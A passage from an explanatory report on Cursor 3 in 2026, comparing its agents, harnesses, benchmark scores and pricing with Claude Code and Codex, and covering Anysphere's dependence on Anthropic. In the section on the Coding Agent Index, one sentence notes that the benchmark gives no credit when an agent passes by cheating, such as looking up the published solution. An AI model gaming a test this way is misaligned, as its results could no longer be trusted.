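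Anysphere said in its June documentation that it would continue to improve both interfaces, though in the launch post Truell and Asif had promised to invest in the IDE "until codebases are self-driving".

### Projects

On 10 September 2026, Anysphere released Projects in beta. In a Project, the developer talks to a coordinator agent, which writes no code itself and gives the work to subagents. Lindh says in *Introducing Projects* that a Project can keep its context for months and use thousands of subagents.

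The coordinator runs on its own cloud machine and keeps a set of files that all its agents share. If one agent works out how to test a service, it can leave instructions in those files for the others. Like Automations, the coordinator can also start work without a new request.

The main change for developers is that they review less. Anysphere used Projects for migrations, such as replacing its page-styling system over hundreds of pull requests. Engineers checked every pull request closely at first, then checked fewer as the fixes held up. Another Project, which keeps the company's visual components consistent, was on course to affect 20 to 100 pull requests a day. Reading them all at five minutes each would take from 1 hour 40 minutes to more than eight hours, so the engineer looked only where it seemed necessary.

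This is sensible for repetitive changes if the first ones are representative, but a coordinator can repeat a mistake many times before anyone samples a pull request that reveals it.

Lindh reports that new users of Projects at Anysphere merged 30% more pull requests and that its heaviest users merged six times as many. Like Truell's 35% figure, these counts come from the company's own engineers and don't account for the size of each change, so a coordinator raises them just by splitting a migration into small pieces. The heaviest users probably also had work that suited Projects.

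In October Anysphere also released a toolkit for teams to define their own agents in code. In *Introducing the Agent SDK*, Lalkaka describes an agent that a Cursor team built in about a day. It checks every pull request in the company's main codebase against a collection of past lessons and points out contradictions. Agents like this can take over some of the routine checking, as long as someone keeps the lessons correct.

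### The November rewrite

The April version of the Agents Window had a new interface, but the app around it still contained VS Code. Bug reports that users filed from the window show both a VS Code version and a Cursor version. When SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, it also introduced an Agents Window rewritten to work without VS Code's internals.

*Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) reports SpaceX's claim that the rewritten app is three to ten times faster and uses less memory. AlternativeTo reports that the agent interface is three times as responsive, a figure that also comes from SpaceX. A faster interface would make it easier to move between dozens of agents, but it wouldn't shorten the time a model takes to write code or a person takes to read it.

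The company also presented the rewrite as a demonstration of the product, saying that a small team of engineers, project managers and designers had used Grok Build's own agents to finish it in a few weeks rather than the several months it had expected. The editor and existing agent sessions continued to work, and the new Agents Window went into open beta, with a wider release planned for the following weeks.

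## How did Cursor 3 differ from Claude Code and Codex?

Cursor 3 differed mainly by including a full code editor and letting developers choose among several companies' models. Claude Code and Codex could also run several agents at once. Tests that run the same model in different products have no consistent winner. In the summer of 2026, Cursor got better results than Claude Code with one Anthropic model, but worse results than Codex with two OpenAI models.

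### The three products in April 2026

| | Cursor 3 | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main interface | Agents Window alongside an IDE | Terminal, with desktop, web and IDE versions | Terminal and desktop app, with web and IDE versions |
| Where agents run | Developer's computer, company server or cloud | Developer's computer or cloud | Developer's computer or cloud |
| Parallel work | One list of agents, in worktrees or on cloud machines | Several sessions, with worktrees and helper agents | Several tasks, in worktrees or in the cloud |
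| Models | Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google's and Composer | Anthropic's | OpenAI's by default |
| Editing by hand | Built in | In a separate editor | In a separate editor |
| Review | Diffs, agents' videos, pull request controls and Bugbot | Diffs, and an agent that reviews pull requests | Diffs, and an agent that reviews pull requests |
| Permissions | Approval requests and a sandbox; cloud agents have their own machines | Approval requests or automatic screening; sandbox optional | Sandbox, with rules on when to ask |

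A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files a command can change and whether it can reach the internet.

Developers could use Cursor's built-in editor without using its agents, because they could run Claude Code in the editor's terminal. At Speak, the editor was a reason to keep Cursor installed even though Claude Code did most of the work.

Claude Code and Codex could also run more models than the table suggests. Codex's terminal version accepts other companies' models. *Claude Code vs. Cursor CLI*, a comparison page from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes results for Claude Code running several Chinese models, such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Cursor let developers use both Claude and GPT on one project without special setup, under one account and with all the conversations in one place.

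### How the rivals' harnesses work

In their source-code study of eleven harnesses, Barbaste and colleagues also describe how Claude Code and Codex differ. They examined a copy of Claude Code's source code that became public in March 2026 and the July release of Codex. Cursor isn't among the eleven and appears only in a survey of the wider market, so the study's findings may not hold for its harness.

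Claude Code gives the model 43 tools. Describing all of them in every prompt would use many tokens, so the harness loads some descriptions only when the model needs them. It also sorts the model's requests by whether they can safely run at the same time. In the login repair, the agent could read the login file and its test file together, but edits would run one after another. The harness runs tools in parallel only if its programmers have marked them as safe.

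The main agent in Claude Code can start helper agents, which can start their own. Some helpers begin with a copy of the main conversation, so prompt caching makes them cheaper than helpers that start with a different prompt.

Codex has 25 to 30 tools, and the model can combine them by writing a short program that calls several in turn. An agent also keeps notes from one session to the next. The July version contained about 1.1 million lines of code, but much of it had little to do with fixing bugs. Plugins, voice features and the connections between Codex's apps together accounted for hundreds of thousands of lines.

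The clearest difference is in safety. Codex uses a sandbox enforced by the operating system, with versions for three systems. Its rules determine which commands can run, and a model can review approval requests. The March version of Claude Code also had a sandbox, but users had to turn it on.

An agent might run a test script that mistakenly tries to delete a folder outside the project. Codex's sandbox can block the deletion even if neither the model nor the developer noticed the mistake. In Claude Code without the sandbox, the developer or the screening system has to catch the mistake before the script starts. A sandbox can also block legitimate work, such as installing a library from the internet, and the developer then has to grant an exception.

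Claude Code and Codex both have a plan mode, as Cursor does, and both instruct a main agent to coordinate helper agents on larger jobs.

They also became more alike during 2026. Barbaste and colleagues compared the April and July versions of eight harnesses and found that Codex had adopted Claude Code's names for hooks. Hooks are points where users can have the harness run their own scripts, for example to format code after every edit. Codex could also import a user's Claude Code sessions and settings, which made switching easier. Nine of the eleven harnesses supported skills, which are files of instructions in a shared format that an agent loads when a task calls for them.

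### Which differences remained in December?

By December 2026, Cursor still differed from Claude Code and Codex in its editor and choice of models, but no longer in where developers could use its agent. *Compare Coding Agents*, an index from the site Amplifying, compares Claude Code and Codex across terminal, IDE, desktop, web, cloud and mobile versions. It estimates that Claude Code had opened 4.2 million public pull requests and Codex's cloud version 5.1 million, so neither needed a developer to open a pull request by hand once the work was finished.

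Who copied whom is less clear. Codex had a cloud service and a desktop app before Cursor 3 came out. Cursor also added a terminal version, which is how both rivals had started. All three companies were moving towards a similar product, and the source-code study gives firmer evidence of Codex copying Claude Code than of either copying Cursor.

Cursor's choice of models had also become less secure, since OpenAI had only postponed cutting off Cursor's access to OpenAI models. Without those models, Cursor would lose much of what distinguished it, regardless of its interface.

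Other software had begun to offer a similar choice. In June 2026 the data company Databricks released Omnigent, an open-source program that runs Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other harnesses through a common interface and applies the same sandbox and rules to all of them. A company could use Omnigent to put Claude and GPT in one workspace while still running each model in its maker's own harness.

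### Why use one workspace, or the model maker's own product?

The strongest argument for Cursor is that no company's model stays ahead for long, and the best model for a hard job may be a waste of money on an easy one. A developer who uses Cursor can switch models without learning a new tool. They also have an editor in the same tool when the agent gets something wrong.

Cursor published figures in July 2026 that show how much money is at stake. They come from CursorBench, the company's own test, which uses tasks from real Cursor sessions:

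| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, maximum | 72.9% | $18.02 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 scored nearly nine points higher than GPT-5.5 on CursorBench but cost about four times as much. The extra cost might be worth it for a difficult migration but not for a change to a button. Anysphere chose the tasks and also makes Composer, so the Composer result especially needs outside confirmation. CursorBench also runs every model in Cursor's harness, so it can't show whether Claude or GPT would have done better in another one.

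Anthropic and OpenAI can argue that a model works best in the harness it was trained with. A model trained to edit files with one tool may make more mistakes with another that expects edits in a different format. A company that makes both the model and the harness can train the model on its own tools and adjust the harness for each new model. Cursor has to adapt one product to several other companies' models, which it can't retrain.

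If this argument is right, developers lose some quality whenever they use another company's model in Cursor. If the harness instead makes little difference to the results, developers could use any model in Cursor without losing quality, but they would also have little reason to pay for Cursor's harness. Anysphere would then have to compete on price and on the interface.

### The same model in Cursor and its maker's harness

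Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index provides the most direct comparison. In August 2026, it averaged scores on three benchmarks: DeepSWE, which has long programming tasks; Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a terminal; and SWE-Atlas-QnA, which has questions about how an existing codebase works. The firm tests Cursor CLI, the terminal version of Cursor, so the results don't measure the Agents Window.

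The Opus figures below come from version 1.4 of the index. The GPT figures come from version 1.3, as given in *CodexとCursor CLI*, a page on Artificial Analysis' Japanese site. All the models ran at medium effort, a setting that influences how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Harness | Score | API cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Cursor | 47 | $2.72 | 13.8 min |
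| Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 42 | $1.80 | 6.7 min |
| GPT-5.5 | Cursor | 46 | $2.01 | 6.6 min |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 54 | $2.75 | 6.4 min |
| GPT-5.4 | Cursor | 37 | $1.55 | 8.1 min |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 39 | $2.42 | 7.1 min |

Cursor with Opus beat Claude Code, contrary to what the laboratories' argument implies. Its lead came mostly from the questions about existing code, where it scored 34% to Claude Code's 23%. It was five points ahead on DeepSWE and two points behind on Terminal-Bench. But Cursor took twice as long and cost about 50% more per task, so some of its advantage may have come from doing more work. With the same model at maximum effort, Claude Code scored 52, cost $5.92 and took 15.8 minutes.

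With GPT-5.5, Codex beat Cursor overall. About three quarters of its lead came from DeepSWE, where it scored 57% and Cursor scored 37%. DeepSWE is probably the closest of the three benchmarks to the long jobs that Cursor 3 encourages people to hand over, so Cursor's lower score there is a significant weakness. However, Cursor was 27% cheaper and used 4 million tokens per task, compared with Codex's 7 million. With GPT-5.4, Codex's overall lead was only two points.

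The open-source harness OpenCode scored 65 points with Opus 4.7 and Cursor scored 60 in Artificial Analysis' *Cursor CLI vs. Opencode*, which uses an earlier version of the index. OpenCode cost 25 cents more per task. Its developers don't make Opus, so a harness evidently doesn't need to come from the model's maker to get good results.

These scores can't be compared with the August ones, because Artificial Analysis changed its scoring in July. After the change, an answer to a question about the code counted as correct only if it met every requirement. Cursor's score with Opus 4.7 on those questions fell from 78% to 34%.

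#### Why the headline scores mislead

The comparison pages lead with a much larger gap, with Claude Code at 68 and Cursor at 47 in version 1.4. Claude Code was running Opus 5 and Cursor was running GPT-5.5, so the gap reflects the models more than the products. Within Claude Code, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 at medium effort raised the score from 42 to 64. That 22-point increase is over four times the difference between Cursor and Claude Code with Opus 4.7.

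Rankings therefore went out of date quickly. IT Services Circle's *2026 AI Coding Agent Benchmark* reports that Cursor with Opus 4.7 led the first edition of the index with 61 points. By August, Claude Code and Codex had results with newer models, but Cursor's newest listed models were still Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Composer 2.5. The August pages don't show how Cursor would have done with Opus 5.

#### The newest edition

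Version 2.1 of the index, released in November 2026, has 322 tasks, and each agent tries every task three times. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* explains that in October the firm replaced DeepSWE with a test of whether a real project's maintainers would accept the agent's change. Version 2.1 uses a newer edition of that test. The firm gives no credit when an agent passes by cheating, for example by looking up the published solution.

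The methodology describes a planned comparison that will run the models GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna in many harnesses. This would be a better test than the August figures because it covers newer models, but Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* still listed it as coming soon on 23 November.

The new edition does include a product called Grok Build. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Grok Build* gives it 42 points with Grok 4.7 and Claude Code 58 with Fable 5.2. These scores don't establish how Cursor compares with Claude Code, because the models differ and the entry may refer to a separate terminal agent, also called Grok Build. SpaceX's AI company xAI released that agent in May, six months before Cursor took the name.

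### Do models generally do better in their makers' harnesses?

Most other tests find that models solve few or no more tasks in their own developer's harness than in others. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) ran 80 private tasks in Anthropic's and OpenAI's harnesses and in Deep Agents, a third-party harness. Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in Deep Agents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in Deep Agents. With so few tasks, the test could have missed a moderate difference. For Opus, the uncertainty ranged from a ten-point disadvantage for Anthropic's harness to a 7.5-point advantage.

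Although the overall result for Opus was a near-tie, Anthropic's harness was 9 points behind on tasks in existing projects and almost 24 points ahead on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the data, so the pattern needs a new test, but it suggests that the better harness may depend on the kind of work.

A larger study at Shandong University compared Claude Code with two other harnesses, OpenCode and the roughly 100-line mini-SWE-agent, using five models and nearly 500 tasks. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports that the most elaborate harness and the simplest had equivalent success rates, within a margin of five percentage points, while the third did worse. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered which tasks the agent solved about as often as running the same setup twice. A developer who tries one difficult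 task in both Cursor and Claude Code could therefore easily mistake luck for a difference between the products.

In Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval*, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed 20 of 30 runs in Codex, 19 in Claude Code and 17 in Moonshot's own harness, Kimi Code. The three-run gap could be chance, but there is no sign that the model does better in its own company's harness.

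The best evidence for the laboratories comes from the company-card business Ramp, which compared models in their makers' harnesses with the same models in a simple generic one. The blogger micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, picked out the models that lost most and least:

| Model | Maker's harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
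| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

micjm concludes that the smartest models need their own harness least. The table fits another explanation at least as well: the result depends on who made the model. Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have almost the same score on the general intelligence index that micjm uses, yet Terra lost far more. Both OpenAI models lost nearly ten points, while neither of Anthropic's lost more than half a point. Artificial Analysis found the same pattern in Cursor, where GPT-5.5 did worse than in Codex and Opus 4.7 did better than in Claude Code. OpenAI's models may depend more on the tools they were trained with. With only the extreme cases from Ramp's chart to go on, this is a guess, but it would mean that the laboratories'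 argument is sound for OpenAI and weak for Anthropic.

### The larger effect on cost

Harnesses differ much more in cost and token use than in success rate. In the Shandong study, the cost per task varied by up to three times with the same model. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Golev (2026) tested two Chinese models in three open-source harnesses. Success rates differed by at most eight points, while the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Each harness also tended to fail in its own way with both models. OpenCode agents, for example, often looped without acting until they ran out of time.

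A model maker's own harness may have a cost advantage. Arjmandi estimates that Deep Agents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness with Opus 4.8, and 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's with GPT-5.5. Missing usage records make the Opus estimate unreliable, and Anthropic's harness could have been more expensive than Deep Agents.

Prompt caching could explain some of the advantage. In Runta's test with Kimi K3, Claude Code was the most expensive harness, with a median cost of $0.29 per successful run, compared with $0.12 for Codex. Claude Code took 68% of its input from the cache, while Codex took 88%. Artificial Analysis recorded a 97% cache rate for Claude Code with Anthropic's own Opus 5. The tests used different tasks, but Claude Code's savings may depend partly on Anthropic's servers.

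In the August figures, Cursor cost less than Codex with both GPT models but more than Claude Code with Opus. For a business that pays API prices for other companies' models, saving 74 cents per task on GPT-5.5 could matter as much as a few benchmark points.

### Testing the editor

In all these benchmarks, the agent works alone, so they can't measure the value of having an editor at hand. Marceca, Rossi and Mariani (2026) came closer to measuring it in *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs*. They used Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Windsurf, a rival editor, to build five web applications, with people checking the results and asking for corrections. All three products ran the same Claude models.

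The differences between the three editors were narrow. Cursor tended to produce an application faster, while Windsurf's applications were more complete and needed fewer rounds of correction. All three were weakest at writing tests, which accounted for almost half of the errors. The experiments ended in January 2026, before Cursor 3, and didn't include Claude Code or Codex. They suggest that Cursor had no large advantage over other editors using the same model, but testing Cursor's case for keeping the editor would require a comparison with developers who supervise an agent from a terminal.

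## Could Cursor match its rivals' subscription prices?

Anysphere couldn't match its rivals' prices for people who used Claude or GPT heavily. When Cursor 3 came out, a $200 monthly subscription to Claude Code or Codex could cover well over $1,000 of model use at API prices, while Cursor's $200 plan guaranteed $400. The gap was small or absent for lighter users. Cursor also lost ground among the many large companies that paid Anthropic by the token instead of through these subscriptions, so cheap subscriptions explain only part of its trouble.

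### Why a reseller has higher costs

The login repair priced earlier cost a few cents, but larger jobs cost far more. Amplifying's *Cursor* profile lists benchmark tasks from June 2026 that took about 1.5 million tokens each and cost $1.47 with Opus 4.7 or $1.61 with GPT-5.5. A developer who assigned ten such tasks every working day would use a little over $300 worth of tokens a month.

Most of those tokens are repeated. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), the Shandong University study, measured what harnesses send to the model at each step. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions came to 16,600 tokens, not counting the conversation. On one set of hard tasks, Claude Code took 104 steps per task with one Chinese model.

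Anysphere buys these tokens at the API price, or whatever lower price it has negotiated, while Anthropic pays only for the computing. The cost also varies between customers. Sacra's *Cursor shifts to usage based pricing* puts it at a few dollars to $100 an hour, depending on the size of the codebase. A company that charges a flat fee has to absorb that variation, which is harder when it buys the tokens from someone else.

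### The end of Cursor's own flat plan

Cursor had a heavily subsidised subscription of its own until June 2025. The $20 Pro plan allowed 500 requests a month to other companies' models, with each request to Anthropic's Sonnet counting as two. A request could be a quick question or a long agent job. Cursor said the hardest requests cost ten times as much as simple ones, and Willison (2025), in *Cursor*, suspected that the company was losing money on customers who packed a lot of work into each request.

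On 16 June 2025, Anysphere replaced the request limit with $20 of usage at API prices and introduced Ultra, the $200 plan. Pro users kept unlimited autocomplete and unlimited use of Auto, a mode in which Cursor picks the model. They could buy more use of the leading models at cost.

By Cursor's estimate, the typical customer lost little. $20 would cover about 225 requests to Sonnet 4, at about 9 cents each, compared with 250 requests under the old plan. But a developer who mostly sent long agent jobs would lose much more. If each job cost 90 cents, $20 would cover only 22 of them under the new plan, while the old plan would have covered 250, worth $225.

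Many users had understood "unlimited" to cover every model. Under the old plan their access stopped at 500 requests, so some ran up charges they didn't expect. In a forum post, Cursor's staff apologised for communicating the change badly and offered full refunds for unexpected charges between 16 June and 4 July. One user replied that they had never come close to the old limit when they could see it. Another asked why anyone would now choose Cursor over Claude Code with an API key, since both charged the same price for tokens.

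### What $200 bought when Cursor 3 came out

Cursor's *Pricing* page from February 2026 and a July forum answer, *How much usage is available on the $200 subscription?*, give the same allowances, so they very probably applied in April as well:

| Cursor plan | Monthly price | Included usage at API prices | Price per dollar of usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | $20 | $1.00 |
| Pro+ | $60 | $70 | $0.86 |
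| Ultra | $200 | $400 | $0.50 |

The last column assumes that the customer uses the whole allowance. Cursor also gave out bonus usage but didn't guarantee an amount.

Zeff reported that Claude Code and Codex subscribers could get well over $1,000 of usage from a $200 plan. Subscribers who used that much paid at most 20 cents per dollar of usage, less than half of what an Ultra customer paid.

Few people need that much. According to estimates from Cursor that Tessl quotes, someone who used its agent every day typically consumed $60 to $100 a month, and power users often went over $200. The next table compares three levels of use, assuming that Cursor sold extra usage at API prices and gave no bonus:

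| Monthly use at API prices | Lowest price from Cursor | Price on a rival's $200 plan |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | $70 (Pro+ and $10 extra) | $200 |
| $300 | $200 (Ultra) | $200 |
| $1,000 | $800 (Ultra and $600 extra) | $200 |

Of the two $200 plans, the rival's was cheaper only for people whose usage exceeded $400 a month. Cursor 3 was meant for these people, since developers reach $1,000 a month by running several agents all day.

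Anthropic and OpenAI also sold smaller plans. Willison noted in 2025 that Anthropic's $200 plan allowed 20 times the usage of its $20 plan. If that ratio still held in April 2026, the $20 plan included usage worth more than $50 at API prices, compared with $20 on Cursor Pro.

A dollar of usage also buys different amounts of work in different products. At the August benchmark costs given earlier, a task with Opus 4.7 would cost an Ultra customer $1.36 and a Claude Code subscriber 36 cents. With GPT-5.5, where Cursor used fewer tokens than Codex, a task would cost an Ultra customer about $1.00 and a Codex subscriber about 55 cents.

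### What the comparison leaves out

The 20 cents applies only to someone who regularly reaches the rival plan's limits. Claude subscriptions have a five-hour limit and a weekly one, so a developer who works intensely for one week a month can't use the full month's allowance. A Cursor Ultra customer could spend all $400 in that week.

The comparison also leaves out where agents run. *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* found Cursor's cloud agents considerably more mature than its rivals', but using them meant paying a markup on top of API costs. The comparison doesn't include Cursor's own models either, which the company could offer more generously than Claude or GPT.

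Many large companies didn't have a flat plan. Rojas (2026), in *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer*, reports that they paid for Claude Code at API rates, and that the bill had risen from about $6 a day per developer to $13 by spring. Over 21 working days, that is $273 a month, more than the subscription that individuals found generous. Rojas attributes the increase to longer sessions and more automation.

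Cursor dropped the allowance for Claude and GPT from new plans after SpaceX bought it. Its newest subscriptions share a pool of usage with SpaceX's chatbot Grok. The pool refreshes weekly and doesn't cover third-party models. According to Cursor's *Usage and limits* page, customers on the higher tiers can still use those models, but they pay the full API price from prepaid credit, on top of the subscription. Existing Pro, Pro+ and Ultra customers keep a monthly allowance for other companies' models.

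### Were the rivals losing money on purpose?

A subscription can cost less than the same usage at API prices and still make a profit, though reporters usually call the Claude Code and Codex plans subsidised. If a subscriber pays $200 and uses $1,000 worth at API prices, Anthropic breaks even when running the models costs it 20 cents per dollar of that usage. At 10 cents it makes $100, and at 40 cents it loses $200. If the average subscriber uses only $400 worth, the break-even point rises to 50 cents. Outsiders don't know what Anthropic and OpenAI spend to run their models, so they can't tell whether the plans lose money.

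The companies may have set low prices to win customers. Dr Inge, an expert interviewed by LeadDev, calls this penetration pricing: a company charges an unsustainably low fee until people rely on the product, then raises it, as Uber and DoorDash did. Willison pointed out that a professional might justify one $200 subscription but probably not two, so after choosing one they have less reason to try the alternatives.

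Reece (2026) takes the opposite view in *More on Cursor*. He writes that AI prices had fallen to a fraction of what they were a couple of years earlier, and that a flat fee can work as it does for Netflix, where light users offset the cost of heavy ones. He concedes that each extra hour of AI use costs the seller far more than an extra hour of video.

Anthropic's rules are some evidence for the first explanation. The company excluded other companies' harnesses from its flat plans, although a Claude model should cost about the same to run whichever harness sends the request. That looks like an attempt to bring developers into Claude Code and keep them there. But outside agents might run continuously or make poor use of prompt caching, and enough of them would upset the balance between light and heavy users that Reece describes.

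In either case, Anysphere would have needed an 80% discount from Anthropic just to cover the tokens if it sold $1,000 of Claude usage for $200. Even Ultra required a 50% discount to break even on a customer who used the whole allowance, so that plan may have been subsidised too.

### Anthropic tightened its terms while OpenAI loosened them

Anthropic was already adjusting Claude Code's limits when Cursor 3 came out. Parekh (2026) recalls in *AI* that, in the same month, Anthropic stopped heavy users of third-party agents from running them on flat-rate Claude plans. By July, developers who connected a Claude subscription to the open-source harness Pi saw a warning that their usage would be billed per token, outside the plan. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reproduces this warning. The writer preferred OpenCode's interface but couldn't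 use a Claude plan with it.

OpenAI moved the other way. In spring 2026, its *Codex Pricing* page listed the Pro plan's allowance as 10 or 20 times that of the cheaper Plus plan, with "5x" crossed out. In August, Reece noted that a $20 OpenAI subscription also worked in OpenClaw and Xcode, which OpenAI doesn't make, and thought it should work in Cursor too.

By October, Anthropic and OpenAI were also treating their largest customers, who commit to spending millions of dollars a year in return for a discount, differently. Parekh reports, citing managers at three software firms, that Anthropic ended the discount once a customer reached the usage limit in its contract, so the customer had to negotiate a new agreement or pay more. OpenAI was cutting prices to catch up.

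These changes made Anthropic's offer less generous to some customers, but they didn't help Anysphere much. A developer who wanted a flat-rate plan for Claude still had to use Claude Code, and Codex was becoming a better bargain.

### The renewal bills of 2026

Companies on yearly contracts met Cursor's new pricing later than individuals did. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond*, relays interviews by the technology news site The Information with customers who were negotiating renewals. One was an IT consulting firm with 800 licences:

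| | Yearly total | Per licence per month |
|---|---|---|
| Year to May 2026 | about $200,000 | $21 |
| Cursor's quote for the same usage | about $1.5 million | $156 |
| Price after negotiation | $250,000 | $26 |

The drug maker Sanofi and the security company Druva faced Cursor renewal prices about five times higher than the year before. Sanofi's chief digital officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, said he might not renew because he got "a better deal with Claude Code".

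Constantin concludes that the increases were driving companies to Claude Code. Frenehard's remark supports this, but the consulting firm's spending doesn't. The firm expected to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, after paying almost nothing in 2025. That is 40 times what it agreed to pay Cursor and more than six times Cursor's first quote. The firm can't have moved its spending to save money, and it had persuaded Cursor to drop most of the increase.

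The timing also suggests that price wasn't the main cause. In July, The Information reported that companies had moved to Claude Code in large numbers in late 2025 and early 2026, before the consulting firm's contract ended in May. Many stayed even though their costs surged when Anthropic introduced usage-based pricing. Cursor's quotes probably gave companies that already preferred Claude Code another reason to leave.

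The large gap between the quote and the final price suggests that Anysphere would give up a lot of revenue to keep a customer. This evidence comes from three companies that were willing to discuss their disputes, so it doesn't show how common such increases were.

### Where does the 97% saving come from?

Constantin also reports that some companies cut their AI coding bills by as much as 97% by using open-source harnesses instead of either product. The 97% figure almost certainly comes from a pilot that did not involve open-source harnesses.

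CodeStrap, which sells an AI coding system called Larry, ran the pilot with the education company Brainly and announced the results in a press release. Larry cost about 6 cents per feature, roughly 97% less than the $2.48 in Cursor. Larry ran on small, cheap models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, while Cursor ran Anthropic's much more expensive Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Larry also followed a workflow that CodeStrap had built around Brainly's coding rules, and the pilot covered only one kind of code, the layer that connects Brainly's software to its search database.

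Larry was therefore about 41 times cheaper for several reasons. It needed one or two rounds of prompting where Cursor needed three to seven, which might account for a factor of three or four. Much of the rest presumably came from the cheaper models. The release doesn't include a run of Cursor with those models, so readers can't tell how much CodeStrap's software saved. In June the company repeated the 97% figure but promised clients a reduction of 50% to 80%, according to TechIntelPro's *Codestrap Unveils AI Value Factory for Durable Software Outcomes* (2026).

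### How much do open-source harnesses save?

In independent tests that kept the model the same, the saving from using another coding agent instead of Claude Code ranged from very small to large. With Claude Opus 5.5, Liu and Han measured an average cost per attempt of $0.42 in Claude Code and $0.39 in both OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a saving of 7%. With the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 68% less in OpenCode than in Claude Code, and the difference in success rate was small enough to be due to chance.

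A study from the University of California, Berkeley, found a similar range, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) in *The Harness Margin Opportunity*. The most expensive harness cost between 1.1 and 5.1 times as much as the cheapest, depending on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost 71% less in Pi than in Claude Code, with no significant loss of quality. But few companies would run an OpenAI model in Anthropic's harness, so the 71% is a poor guide to what a Codex customer would save.

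Open-source harnesses can also waste tokens. The 40-fold gap in token use that Golev found was between two of them, OpenCode and Goose, though part of the gap may be due to differences in how they count tokens.

Whether switching harnesses saves money depends on how the customer buys tokens now. A company that already pays API prices keeps any savings from the new harness. A developer who makes full use of a $200 Claude plan pays 20 cents per dollar of usage at API prices, and would lose that discount by moving to OpenCode. To break even, the developer would need the new harness to cut API costs by 80%, but the measured saving with Opus 5.5 was 7%.

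Companies could save more by changing models. AT&T began using LiteLLM, software that sends each request to a suitable model, and kept the most advanced models for complex work. An executive quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* said the cost of some advanced tasks, including coding, fell by as much as 56% while quality fell by 2%. Cursor's customers could save a similar amount by choosing among the models it offers.

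## How could Cursor compete with the companies whose models it sold?

Anysphere competed mainly by training its own coding models. Composer 2 and its successor cost a fraction of what Claude and GPT cost, and by May 2026 the successor performed about as well as they did on some tests. This let Cursor offer cheap agents without buying every token from a rival. But Anysphere relied partly on other companies to reduce its dependence on Anthropic and OpenAI. It built both models on the published weights of a Chinese model, and it turned to SpaceX for the computing power to go further.

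### How much did Cursor and Anthropic need each other?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was Cursor's default model in early 2025, according to Sacra's *Claude Code vs. Cursor*. By September, Cursor offered 33 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, according to Contrary Research. The number of models doesn't show how users divided their work among them, and Anysphere doesn't appear to have published each model's share of use, so the evidence that Claude was used most is indirect.

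Anysphere already had some models of its own for narrow, frequent tasks. One predicted the next edit for autocomplete, and another, Apply, merged an agent's suggested code into the developer's files. Cursor relied on other companies' models to plan changes and write most of the code.

Anthropic also depended on Cursor for revenue. VentureBeat reported in 2025 that Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, together brought in about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion in revenue. The article calls this nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, but $1.2 billion is 30% of $4 billion.

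A much higher number also circulates. Amplifying's profile of Cursor mentions a report that Cursor was at one point 40 to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, without giving a date or naming the source. The claim is hard to reconcile with what the two companies were earning:

| Time | Anthropic's annualised revenue | 40% of that | Cursor's whole run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | about $1.4 billion | $560 million | about $100 million |
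| Mid-2025 | about $4 billion | $1.6 billion | about $500 million |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | $3.6 billion | about $1.2 billion |

On each of these dates, Anysphere would have had to pay Anthropic at least three times its revenue. A well-funded startup can spend more than it earns, but probably not by that much for that long. The figure may describe something narrower, such as Anthropic's sales to coding companies, or it may be wrong. Cursor's share was probably well below 30% in mid-2025, since Copilot accounted for part of the $1.2 billion.

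By 2026 Anthropic depended much less on Cursor. Sacra's *Anthropic*, which draws on the company's filing for its stock market listing, says no customer provided more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic's revenue in that period was 13 times what it had been a year earlier, so a customer could spend far more on Claude and still account for a smaller share of revenue.

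Anysphere's best protection was that it could switch its users to another model overnight. Ding argues in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption* that being able to replace its suppliers so easily made Cursor just as easy to replace. Switching also helps only if another supplier isn't a competitor. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market, according to Sacra. Moving to OpenAI wouldn't have solved the problem for Anysphere, because OpenAI also sold a coding agent.

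### What happened to Windsurf

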